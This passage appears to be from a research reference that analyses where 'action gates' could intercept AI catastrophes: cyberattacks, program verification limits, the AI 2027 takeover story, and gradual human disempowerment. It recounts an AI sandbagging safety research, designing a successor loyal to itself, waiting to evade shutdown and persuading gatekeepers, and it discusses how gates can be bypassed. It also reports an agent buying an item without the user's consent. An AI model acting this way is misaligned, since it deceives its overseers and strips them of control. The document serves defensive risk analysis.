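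That is too pessimistic for a gate outside the model, because an attacker who tricks a model into ignoring its instructions still lacks the network owner's signature. But it is roughly right for attackers who have a good downloadable model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of AI-assisted attackers use hosted agents, the gate stops 80 percent of them, and half of the attackers it stops then switch to a downloaded model that works equally well. The interception rate is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24 percent. It falls towards zero as downloadable models catch up with hosted ones, however good the gate is.

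A gate in the attacker's own software is even less useful against deliberate misuse, since the attacker can remove it. Moon and Varshney's proof that a framework enforces its policy covers anything the AI might do, but not a user who replaces the framework. Putting the gate there makes sense for an honest company that worries about its own agent. If the company asks an agent to test one network, the gate can stop it from entering another. That benefit applies to scenarios in which the AI, rather than the user, causes the harm.

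Only a gate on the target's equipment covers attackers who run their own models. Like a gate at the DNA synthesizer, it also covers attackers who use no AI. Some useful rules require no judgement about intent. For example, a backup system can block the deletion of copies less than 30 days old, whoever requests it. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts repeatedly named protected backups and separated networks as barriers that AI could not overcome. This is only language model output, but it is plausible because greater skill does not help an attacker reach a disk that is not connected to anything.

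The weakness of this location is that tens of millions of small businesses would need their own gates, whereas only a few companies run the leading hosted models. Murray and colleagues describe typical small companies as having backups that an intruder can often reach and few controls on outgoing traffic. They also found no shortage of vulnerable victims. If half of all small companies installed perfect gates and attackers could tell which ones had them, the attackers would choose the other half. The gates would protect their owners but might not reduce the total number of attacks.

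Substitution should be harder for critical infrastructure because there are fewer targets. In the scenario with the large electricity network, the attack ends with simultaneous commands to disconnect about 30 substations. A gate could block commands to disconnect more than a few within a short period unless operators at two sites agreed. The rule needs a shared count of disconnections and an exception for genuine faults, since a burning line must be disconnected quickly. A regulator could plausibly require such gates everywhere because there are only a few hundred operators, compared with millions of businesses.

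### When the action is a program

Cyberattacks pose a difficulty that payments and DNA orders do not, because the action an AI agent proposes is often a program. A gate can read the amount of a payment, but it has to work out what a program would do, and two papers from November 2026 prove that no algorithm can always get this right.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. The program must never perform some forbidden operation, such as deleting the backups. For any computation, one can write a program that first runs it internally, without outside effects, and deletes the backups if it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A gatekeeper that always decided correctly could therefore tell whether any given computation finishes. This is the halting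 problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program searches for an exception and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Nobody knows whether the program is safe, because nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. The gatekeeper learns little from a test run, since there could be an exception beyond the last number checked.

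For rules like this one, watching a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no general method can confirm that every safe program is safe. Rules about secrets are harder to check. If a program must publish the same output whatever the secret is, no general method can identify every program that complies, or every program that doesn't. Two outputs that match so far may differ later, and a program that seems to have stopped producing output may only be slow.

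Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for AI agents. They describe an agent as a language model that repeatedly has a computer run a program and reads the result. If an agent is set to run a harmless program and then a dangerous one, whether it reaches the dangerous one depends on whether the first program finishes, which again is the halting problem. They also show that for any algorithm meant to predict whether agents are safe, someone can build an agent that gets the algorithm's prediction about itself and does the opposite, so the prediction is always wrong for that agent.

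Real computers have limited memory and time, so these problems are solvable in principle, but solving them can still take a long time. Franco and Gershenson show that with such limits, checking an agent is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Pérez-Acle shows that with a time limit, a checker that is always right must use almost all of the allowed time on some programs, so checking them may take about as long as running them.

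The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper suggests a broader conclusion than these theorems support. The theorems rule out a method that works for every possible agent, but they leave open a proof about a particular agent. Pérez-Acle explicitly denies that gatekeeping is hopeless. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but an attacker, or an AI trying to get past the gate, has a reason to construct them.

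The theorems also leave two practical options. One is to run the program in an enclosure where every outside effect must pass through a gate. Nobody then has to predict whether the program will ever try to delete a backup, because the gate can block the attempt. Moon and Varshney's proof for typed actions works in a similar way. This option suits the target's equipment, where the deletion would happen, but it doesn't help an AI provider that sends finished code to a customer, since the provider can't supervise the code on the customer's computer.

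The other option is to refuse every program that the gate cannot prove safe. Such a gate is sound, meaning it never lets a forbidden program through, but it must refuse some harmless ones. For example, it could accept only programs written in a restricted language that has no command for deleting files. Pérez-Acle suggests that a gate needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Such a list can exist if the operator needs only certain kinds of useful programs, but not if the gate must allow every safe program.

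The interception rate then depends on how much useful work the operator will give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents write 1,000 programs a day, and a sound gate approves 600 and refuses 400, including all the dangerous ones. If the company never runs the refused programs, the gate intercepts every dangerous program. If employees review the refused programs and release one in ten of the dangerous ones, the rate is 90 percent. If they run all 400 on a computer without a gate because they have a deadline to meet, the rate is zero, even though the proof about the gate is still correct.

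## A sudden takeover by a misaligned AI

Employees at the company in the last example ran programs that the gate had blocked because they were under pressure to meet a deadline. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of an AI takeover, the United States government is under similar pressure. It fears that China will overtake it, so it lets a developer keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers. Within about a year that system's successor is running factories and weapons, and in 2030 a later system kills everyone.

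The AI in the story is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. Chin calls this kind of catastrophe a sudden loss of control because the AI becomes superintelligent very quickly. The takeover itself takes nearly three years, and humans approve most of it.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the "race" ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and later added a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control.

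Neither ending is a forecast in the usual sense. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that vague claims are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but that a detailed story is useful even if it is unlikely. The AI Futures Project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, though the order of events matters more for gates than the dates.

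In September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and, except on a narrow range of claims that could be checked, rewarded seeming honest as much as being honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and gives no weight to what people want.

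Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data center, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design the next model as long as it looks trustworthy. It therefore does deliberately poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it. OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious when they find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves the copies' performance on some safety tasks. A committee of company and government representatives hears the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

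The table below breaks the takeover into seven steps. The last column rates each step using the three conditions for gateability. These ratings are original to this reference.

| Step | Channel | Who carries it out | Does it look authorized? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged safety research (2027) | Work inside the developer | Agent-4 | Yes, OpenBrain assigned the work | Good mediation, since monitors read all the code. Poor decidability, since sabotage looks like a failed experiment. Many substitutes |
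| A successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 (late 2027) | Work inside the developer | Agent-4 designs it and OpenBrain deploys it | Yes, after some debate | Good mediation, since deployment is one decision. A gate can check for approval but not for loyalty. Few substitutes at first |
| Advice to the committee and the government (from late 2027) | Speech to humans | Officials who follow the advice | Yes | Poor on all three conditions |
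| Control of weapons (2028) | Weapons | Agent-5, once generals have taken humans out of the loop | Yes | Good mediation. A gate can check for a human order but not whether the threat is real. Few substitutes while humans hold the weapons |
| New factories (2028) | Factories, money and contracts | Workers and robots directed by Agent-5 | Yes, governments waive the usual rules | Good mediation. A gate can check totals but not purposes. Other countries offer substitutes |
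| A sham peace treaty (2029) | Speech to humans, computer hardware | The American and Chinese governments | Yes, under international monitoring | Good mediation. Inspectors can check which model runs on the chips but not what it wants. Few substitutes |
| The final attack (2030) | Laboratories and weapons | Consensus-1, the AI installed under the treaty | No | Good mediation and decidability in principle. The AI already controls the machines and could disable their gates |

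### Permission first, force last

Six of the seven steps look authorized. The exception is the attack, in which the AI releases biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. A checker could recognize an order to do this much more easily than sabotaged research. But by 2030 the AI manages most of the relevant industry, and governments accept almost everything it recommends. A software gate on the weapons would probably run on systems the AI maintains, and a human gatekeeper would have been taking its advice for two years.

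The AI chooses this order. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that humans could still likely "pull the plug". So it waits, mostly follows the rules, and breaks them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will notice. A gate on dangerous actions would give it another reason to wait. Earlier examples of substitution involved switching to another route, but a patient AI can also wait until the gate is gone and use the same route.

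Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. They say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong a claim for the generals' decision to take humans out of the loop, though much of what persuades the government is fear of China. The Chinese leader, frightened by his own researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

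A gate's value depends on when in the takeover it applies. Let d be the probability that the gate detects the dangerous act, and h the probability that the gate still works and is controlled by people who would refuse the act. Before accounting for substitution, the interception rate is d × h. With invented numbers, a gate on safety research might have d = 0.05 and h = 0.95, because humans are still in charge but sabotage is hard to detect. A gate on the final attack might have d = 0.95 and h = 0.05. Each would stop about 5 percent of takeovers. A gate on weapons and factories in early 2028, with both values at 0.5, would stop 25 percent.

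On these numbers, the best place for a gate is in the middle of the scenario. But even an h of 0.5 may be too high, because *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. If h were 0.1 by early 2028, the gate on weapons and factories would also stop only 5 percent. To stop more, the gate would have to be in place before the AI became influential, and be controlled by people who do not depend on the AI's advice.

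### Rules on factories, compute and weapons

The best argument for gates against a takeover is that an AI needs resources to replace humans, and it has to acquire them while humans can still refuse. As the RAND team pointed out, an AI that killed everyone would also have to keep running without the people who maintain it. Without robots to operate power plants and repair data centers, it would soon lose its electricity.

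In *AI 2027*, the robots come from special economic zones, where governments waive ordinary regulations to speed up a military build-up. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month and using most of their new manufacturing capacity to build more capacity. Production on this scale is hard to hide and easy to count, so a cap on robots or automated factories would be boundary-enforceable, like the cap on greenhouse gases in the previous RAND example. The cap would not directly stop the AI from killing people, but it would make an attack self-defeating for an AI that wants to survive, as this one does.

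The cap would need to be well below the number of robots the AI requires. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that an autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, and that trade with humans would make it grow faster. If the number of robots doubled every year, a cap at a quarter of the required number would take effect two years before the AI was ready. If it doubled every six months, the cap would take effect only one year before.

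A gate on computing power could act earlier, because AI research and the training of successors both need large data centers. In the story, officials agree on an emergency system to shut down data centers if anything suspicious happens. OpenBrain also closes some high-bandwidth internet connections, which makes an earlier model's weights much harder to steal. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, the file is about 10 terabytes, so copying it out would now take more than three months. This bandwidth limit is a good gate because it restricts a quantity, needs no judgement about anyone's intentions and hardly slows research. It would also hinder an AI that tried to copy itself out, but not Agent-4, whose plan is to stay where it is.

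A more useful gate would block the deployment of a successor without signed approval from people outside the company. OpenBrain's committee is already a rough version of this, and it fails narrowly. If continued use of Agent-4 had required a two-thirds majority, six votes out of ten would not have been enough. Some members might have voted differently under that rule, and a later committee would have had to rely on tests that the AI had helped design. Still, the rule would make a pause the default when the evidence is unclear, as it is in the story.

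Rules on weapons could also stop this takeover in 2028. A checker can easily enforce a rule that a human must approve each attack, but the generals drop it because Agent-5 has convinced them that China is building terrifying new weapons. The Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. A rule that binds only one country is therefore unlikely to last. A treaty could bind both, and large data centers and factories are fairly easy to inspect.

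The treaty in the story fails because inspectors verify that America has replaced Agent-5 with Consensus-1, but not whose interests Consensus-1 serves. The American and Chinese AIs have designed it to serve themselves. If a treaty instead limited the number of robots, or kept AI systems from controlling weapons, inspectors would not need to know what the AIs wanted. The main difficulty would be getting both governments to agree to it. They created the special economic zones because they consider ordinary rules too slow, and they would have to accept much stricter ones during an arms race.

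### Does every takeover wait?

Other published takeover stories are often too vague for the gateability test. Chin notes that arguments for a sudden loss of control typically do not spell out the physical steps to catastrophe. The usual claim is that a superintelligence would seek power whatever its goals were, and that disaster would follow by default. That may be right, but it does not specify an actuation channel, so nobody can tell where to put a gate.

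Chin models one fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and builds drones, causing human extinction. The scenario should not count as independent support for the pattern because its ending is so similar to that of *AI 2027*. The safeguards in this model mostly act early, such as halting development when AI systems approach dangerous levels of automated research. This fits the table above, because a halt works while humans still control the developer.

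Chin's historical comparison is the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 percent six months earlier, but he could do little to keep the armed forces from turning against him. The state had already given the soldiers weapons and access to a command system, so they did not need to steal or break into either. A gate under military control would not have protected Allende. Because Chin chose a coup that succeeded, the case shows only that people with authorized access can act this way.

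The scenarios that AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala calls "disjunctive", because any one of them would be enough for a catastrophe, offer a better comparison. In the classic version, an AI improves itself, escapes to the internet, secretly gathers resources and then attacks. Its unauthorized acts begin with the escape, when humans still run the gates. A gate on the developer's network might stop the escape, and gates at cloud providers and banks might make it harder for the AI to get computing power and money.

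Another of Sotala's scenarios is closer to *AI 2027*. A large technology company follows the advice of its strategy AI, which never leaves its confinement. The advice makes the company more powerful, and code written by the AI secretly sabotages other developers' projects. Eventually the company becomes too powerful for society to stop. The outputs reaching a gate around the AI would be advice and software, both of which the company wants. A gate at the other developers might catch some of the sabotage, but the code is hard to understand.

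In a third scenario, many AI systems exist and none is especially powerful. Each expects a rival to become stronger, so it acts early despite poor odds. Several cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. This reverses the order of *AI 2027*, because the openly dangerous acts come first, while humans still control weapons, laboratories and networks. Gates would probably work better here than in any other takeover scenario.

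The pattern in *AI 2027* therefore appears in other scenarios too, but it depends on an AI that gains by waiting. Agent-4 has few serious rivals, and its influence grows every month. Competition could make an AI hurry, although the American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* avoid this by making a deal.

The interception rate thus depends heavily on the mix of patient and hasty takeovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gates stop 5 percent of patient takeovers and 60 percent of hasty ones. They would then stop 16 percent of all takeovers if one in five were hasty, and 49 percent if four in five were. Gates might also change the mix, since an AI that expects an early attempt to fail has a reason to wait.

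### Apollo Research's survey of scenarios

A larger collection of scenarios would show how common each pattern is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for Apollo Research. They looked for passages that either narrated the events leading to an outcome or gave a detailed logical argument for how an AI could cause it. They kept the 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control.

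Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. Four describe human extinction, two describe engineered pandemics, and two describe the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four describe a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption, and a case of human manipulation. *AI 2027* is among the 12.

Stix and colleagues grade scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The grades are:

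- Deviation: an event that causes some harm but is easy to contain, with damage below about $1.4 billion. The figure adapts a threshold that the US government used for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control: an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control: an event that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Eight of the concrete scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None is a deviation, so Stix and colleagues suggest not using the term "loss of control" for the small failures of today's AI systems.

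The severity and persistence grades are less informative than two separate measures would be, because the team used the same estimate of economic damage for both. A terrible but brief catastrophe therefore cannot score high on severity and low on persistence. The scores are also logarithmic. By the study's formula, damage of $30 billion scores about 71 out of 100, while extinction, valued at $550 trillion, scores 100. The loss from extinction is about 18,000 times as large, so the scores are unsuitable as scenario weights.

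The survey also can't tell us how many scenarios action gates could intercept. Stix and colleagues classified the scenarios by outcome rather than by mechanism, because most had several mechanisms, often cascading, that were largely impossible to separate consistently. They did not estimate how likely any scenario is. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their survey leaves out worlds in which people survive but never regain control, which this report counts as catastrophes.

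One of the bounded scenarios, taken from Kalra and Boudreaux, does include an early act that a gate could intercept. An AI locks human administrators out of systems that run critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists and recovery is slow. A gate could have required a second person's approval before anyone, human or AI, removed an administrator's access. Unlike Agent-5, this AI has not first won permission to take control.

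### Limiting what an AI is allowed to do

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI's deployment context, affordances and permissions, all of which people can change without understanding the AI's goals. The deployment context is the AI's task and the place where it works. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that selects targets. Affordances are the resources through which an AI can affect the world, such as internet access or an email account. Permissions determine what it may do with those resources. For example, an AI might be allowed to read social media posts but not publish any.

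An action gate is one way to enforce permissions. Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and considering every action a new affordance would make possible. Considering every action is much harder for a general command line than for an email account.

In a small incident from their study, a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but it bought the item without asking. OpenAI had trained the agent to request consent before irreversible actions, but the training failed. A gate that refused every payment without the user's confirmation would have stopped this purchase whatever the agent had learned. But this incident was only a deviation, and in the more severe scenarios the AI may have persuaded the humans who can confirm an action.

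Following the advice on deployment context could interrupt *AI 2027* much earlier. Stix and colleagues list critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes contexts, and argue that people should reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. If OpenBrain refused to let Agent-4 do AI research, Agent-4 could not design Agent-5. But OpenBrain would also lose a system that speeds up algorithmic progress about fifty-fold, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

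Stix and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to weaken the limits over time. As AI systems improve, companies and governments will have more to gain from giving them wider access, and advanced systems may persuade people to grant more or may get around the limits themselves. Eventually, they argue, society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has or could get everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so the danger would remain even if the AI had the right goals.

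They conclude that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control. The argument is theoretical, gives no probabilities, and depends heavily on the time allowed, since even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over centuries. As with the saboteur who can keep trying, a gate that halved the yearly risk would help less over longer periods, even if people always kept it in place.

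## A gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI to seek influence, as Agent-4 did by deceiving people. Companies, governments and individuals hand work to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply, until people can no longer influence the society they live in. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, later took over ARIA's gatekeeper programme.

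### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these systems cannot function without human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. The figures overlap because people spend their wages. Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI replaces that work, companies will have less reason to produce what people want.

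Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems can now produce and spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survives partly because AI systems can easily reproduce it.

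States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong, and the comparison is stronger without it, because these countries show that people can be comfortable and still have little say in how they are governed.

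Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The three systems may not correct one another, because a remedy in one can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now rely on the government for their livelihood, and it no longer needs them for revenue. *Position* recommends passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to help people, but the tax would also make those governments more dependent on AI revenue.

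### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have already worn down trust and institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

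One step in this story suits an action gate, since a grid operator could limit sudden disconnections. But in Kasirzadeh's account, even a modest shock could cause a sufficiently fragile society to collapse. If a gate stopped the cyberattack, the same damage might come a year later from a bank failure or a drought. The gate would give people more time, which helps only if they use it to repair the institutions.

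In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, society as a whole drifts away from what people want, even though each AI system may do exactly what its user asked. This can happen without a triggering event or a failure, and the economy may grow quickly throughout.

### From paid work to political power

In Chin's model of this scenario, capable AI leads to the loss of paid work, which leaves people unable to afford to live. The version below extends this chain to the state, following Kulveit and colleagues. The ratings were made for this reference.

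| Step | Mediation | Decidability | No open substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company gives an employee's tasks to an AI | Fair, since somebody grants the AI access | Poor, since it looks like any other software purchase | Poor, since a competitor can automate instead |
| People lose their wages | Poor, since many jobs are simply never advertised | Poor, since companies also cut jobs for other reasons | Poor, since work can move abroad |
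| The state comes to rely on taxes from AI profits | Poor, since no single act causes the change | Good for measuring the share, but there is nothing to refuse | Poor, since the state needs the money from somewhere |
| The state automates its police, courts and offices | Good, since each office changes hands by a decision | Good for whether a human holds the office, poor for whether she really decides | Fair, since a country has only one government, though it can use contractors |
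| Citizens can no longer reverse the change | Poor, since this is a lost ability and not an act | Poor, since nobody may know until they try | Does not apply |

Almost every act in the chain is lawful, and somebody wants each one. A gate that blocked a hospital from using a better diagnostic system would do obvious harm and prevent no identifiable catastrophe. Chin similarly argues that safeguards early in the chain are difficult because capable AI is "largely desirable". He would therefore put most of the effort into managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs.

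Automating the state is the most promising step to gate, because it involves recognizable decisions about a limited number of offices and removes the people who could refuse to carry out orders.

### What a running total can limit

Because the harm comes from the total, the obvious rule is to keep a count and cap it. Suppose a company allows its AI systems to make at most N decisions a day without human approval. Let n be the number made so far that day. The gate allows another decision only if n + 1 ≤ N, and then adds one to n. Since n starts each day at zero and increases only when this condition holds, it never exceeds N.

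In Moon and Varshney's framework, this is a state invariant, a rule that concerns only the recorded state. Their proof method could therefore guarantee it if effect exclusivity holds.

A cap on each company's decisions does not limit the total across the economy. If 1,000 companies can each make up to 10,000 decisions a day, the total cannot exceed 10 million, but it can reach 50 million if 4,000 more companies open with the same cap.

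A cap on the proportion of decisions works better. If AI makes no more than half the decisions in every company, it makes no more than half in total, however many companies there are. But this holds only among companies that follow the rule. Suppose two countries start with equally large economies, and the number of decisions in each is proportional to the size of its economy. One country limits AI to half of all decisions and grows by 2 percent a year. The other lets AI make 90 percent and grows by 10 percent. At first, AI makes 70 percent of the decisions in the two countries together. After 20 years it makes about 83 percent, even though the first country has kept to its limit. These numbers are invented, but Kulveit and colleagues warn of the same outcome, in which the most powerful economies are those whose people have the least influence.

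A proportional cap also requires a definition of a decision. When an AI sets prices for 40,000 products, it may have made one decision or 40,000. A company could stay under the cap by having employees approve thousands of trivial matters. Counting AI systems instead is no easier, because one system can run as many copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats the definition of a single AI agent as a legal problem in its own right. Money and computing power are easier to measure, but a small payment can matter more than a large one.

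### A required human signature

A government could instead require a human signature for certain acts, such as court judgments, new regulations and arrests. A gate can check that the signature is genuine and that the signer holds the office, but not that she understood what she signed. An official who must approve 2,400 documents in an eight-hour day has 12 seconds for each, and if she asks an AI to summarize them, she depends on the kind of system she is meant to supervise.

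*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests another way the signature could lose its meaning. It predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous AI. If these teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work may drift away from what people want while humans are still doing it, and the teams would still pass every signature check.

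The rule is more useful if its purpose is to keep the state dependent on people. Suppose every arrest needs a judge's signature and no judge may sign more than 20 warrants a day. A government that wants to arrest 100,000 opponents then needs 5,000 days of judges' work, or 50 working days from 100 willing judges. In that time, other judges can object and the public can find out. This works even if the judges are no wiser than an AI, provided they are numerous and free to refuse.

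I think this is the strongest case for a gate in the scenario. It combines a signature with a count, both of which a program can check, and one court system can hold the record. Its weakness is that the government controls the gate and can appoint obedient judges or abolish the limit, much as the generals in *AI 2027* took humans out of the loop. The gate also doesn't address wages or culture.

A different rule could have the gate refuse any delegation of public authority that lacks an expiry date, to protect people's ability to change their minds. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose any realistic way to restore human influence. But an expiry date helps only if somebody can still do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will replace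 those skills. After 20 years of routine renewals, there may be no trained officials to take over.

### An action gate or a law?

An action gate could be a counter that blocks a company's AI system at its ten-thousandth decision, and a law could require every company to install one. DNA screening also involves both a gate and a law, but there a single gate can stop a dangerous order. One company's counter would prevent almost none of the loss of human influence, because the protection depends on how many companies are covered.

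Chin's historical comparison illustrates the difference. In the flash crash of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices, which recovered within half an hour. An exchange can guard against such crashes with a gate that halts trading when prices fall too fast, because orders pass through its computers. The labor market has no equivalent place where a program could halt the replacement of workers.

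Some registers come closer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, and a land registry could help enforce this by refusing to record an owner that is not a person or a company controlled by people. It would be harder to detect a human owner who merely follows an AI's instructions. Even if people keep ownership, they may still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

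They also propose mandatory human oversight and limits on AI autonomy, but expect these to be mostly "stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and it works poorly unless other countries adopt it too. *How to Count AIs*, which considers whether AI-run corporations would hasten disempowerment, also concludes that some kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies. An estimate of what action gates can do should not count the effects of a worldwide political agreement, so the interception rate here is probably close to zero.

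### Is the scenario too vague to count?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios are implausible because they leave out how people react. He says Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse, but not feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Jedlička also expects the path to vary by region, since the European Union, for example, protects workers more than the United States does.

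Kulveit and colleagues wrote before this critique, but they do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They argue that companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence politics and culture, and that governments with AI-assisted police may be able to prevent protests from growing. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too briefly, and he is right that they don't show resistance would fail, but his examples don't show that it would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and strikes have worked better largely because employers needed the strikers, an advantage Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose.

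Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that accumulative risk is too complex to assess. She replies that recognizing the complexity is an advantage, because regulators would then know to monitor how harms in different sectors combine. This is a good reason to monitor them, but it does not help estimate a probability. She acknowledges that researchers still need to build and validate models of these interactions.

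Vagueness alone is a poor reason to give the scenario no weight, since, as Lifland noted, a vaguer claim is more likely to be true. But vagueness does prevent a careful estimate of where a gate would work. Jedlička's criticism is stronger against the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", since that requires resistance to fail everywhere and forever. He doesn't rule that outcome out, though, and gives no probability.

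Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance, in addition to other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. Since the total risk cannot exceed 100 percent, anyone who accepts his figure must assign at least half of that total to this scenario. The figure is one person's judgement, not the output of a model.

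The weight given to the gradual loss of influence has a large effect on the effective share. In the invented four-scenario example used earlier, this scenario had a weight of 0.20 and an interception rate of zero, and the effective share was 40 percent. If a skeptic removes the scenario and scales up the other weights proportionally, the share rises to 50 percent. If the scenario's weight is instead 0.50, the least that Critch's figure allows, the share falls to 25 percent. Dividing the scenario into several categories could also change its weight.

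The share rises to 50 percent only because the skeptic has removed a risk that gates could not stop. Jedlička's argument does not fully justify removing it, because he expects resistance to lead to conflict, which may be violent. If the whole 0.20 were reassigned to a war that gates had a 10 percent chance of preventing, the share would be 42 percent.

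## How the estimate depends on the list of scenarios

The skeptic in the last example raised the share by removing a scenario. An analyst can change the share at least as much by dividing one scenario into several.

In the four-scenario example, gates had an interception rate of 0.8 for a pandemic, 0.5 for a cyberattack, 0.2 for a takeover and zero for a gradual loss of influence. An analyst who doesn't know which scenario is most likely might weight them equally. The effective share is then the average of the four rates, 37.5 percent.

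Suppose two more analysts agree with the first about every gate but divide the scenarios differently. The second, after reading Kulveit and colleagues, lists the loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state separately. She now has six categories, gives each a sixth of the weight and gets 25 percent. The third, who works in biosecurity, keeps the loss of influence as one category but lists pandemics started by amateurs, by terrorist groups and by states separately. If gates stop 80 percent of each kind of pandemic, he gets about 52 percent.

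In general, if n categories have equal weights and their rates add up to S, dividing a category with rate r into k categories changes the share from S / n to

(S + (k − 1) × r) / (n + k − 1).

As k grows, the result approaches r. With enough subdivisions, equal weights can therefore produce almost any share between zero and 80 percent.

In this example, the second analyst can correct the error by dividing the original quarter among her three new categories, a twelfth each, which keeps the share at 37.5 percent. But she can do this only if she knows which categories are parts of a larger one, and published lists of AI catastrophes differ on that.

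### Three published lists

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks by four kinds of cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race is structural, organizational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are internal to the technology, since people may be unable to control systems more intelligent than they are. The ratings in the next three tables are this reference's own.

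| Cause | Could gates stop it? | Reason | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Partly | A gate can check a DNA order but not the meaning of propaganda | How much of the risk comes from weapons and how much from propaganda and surveillance |
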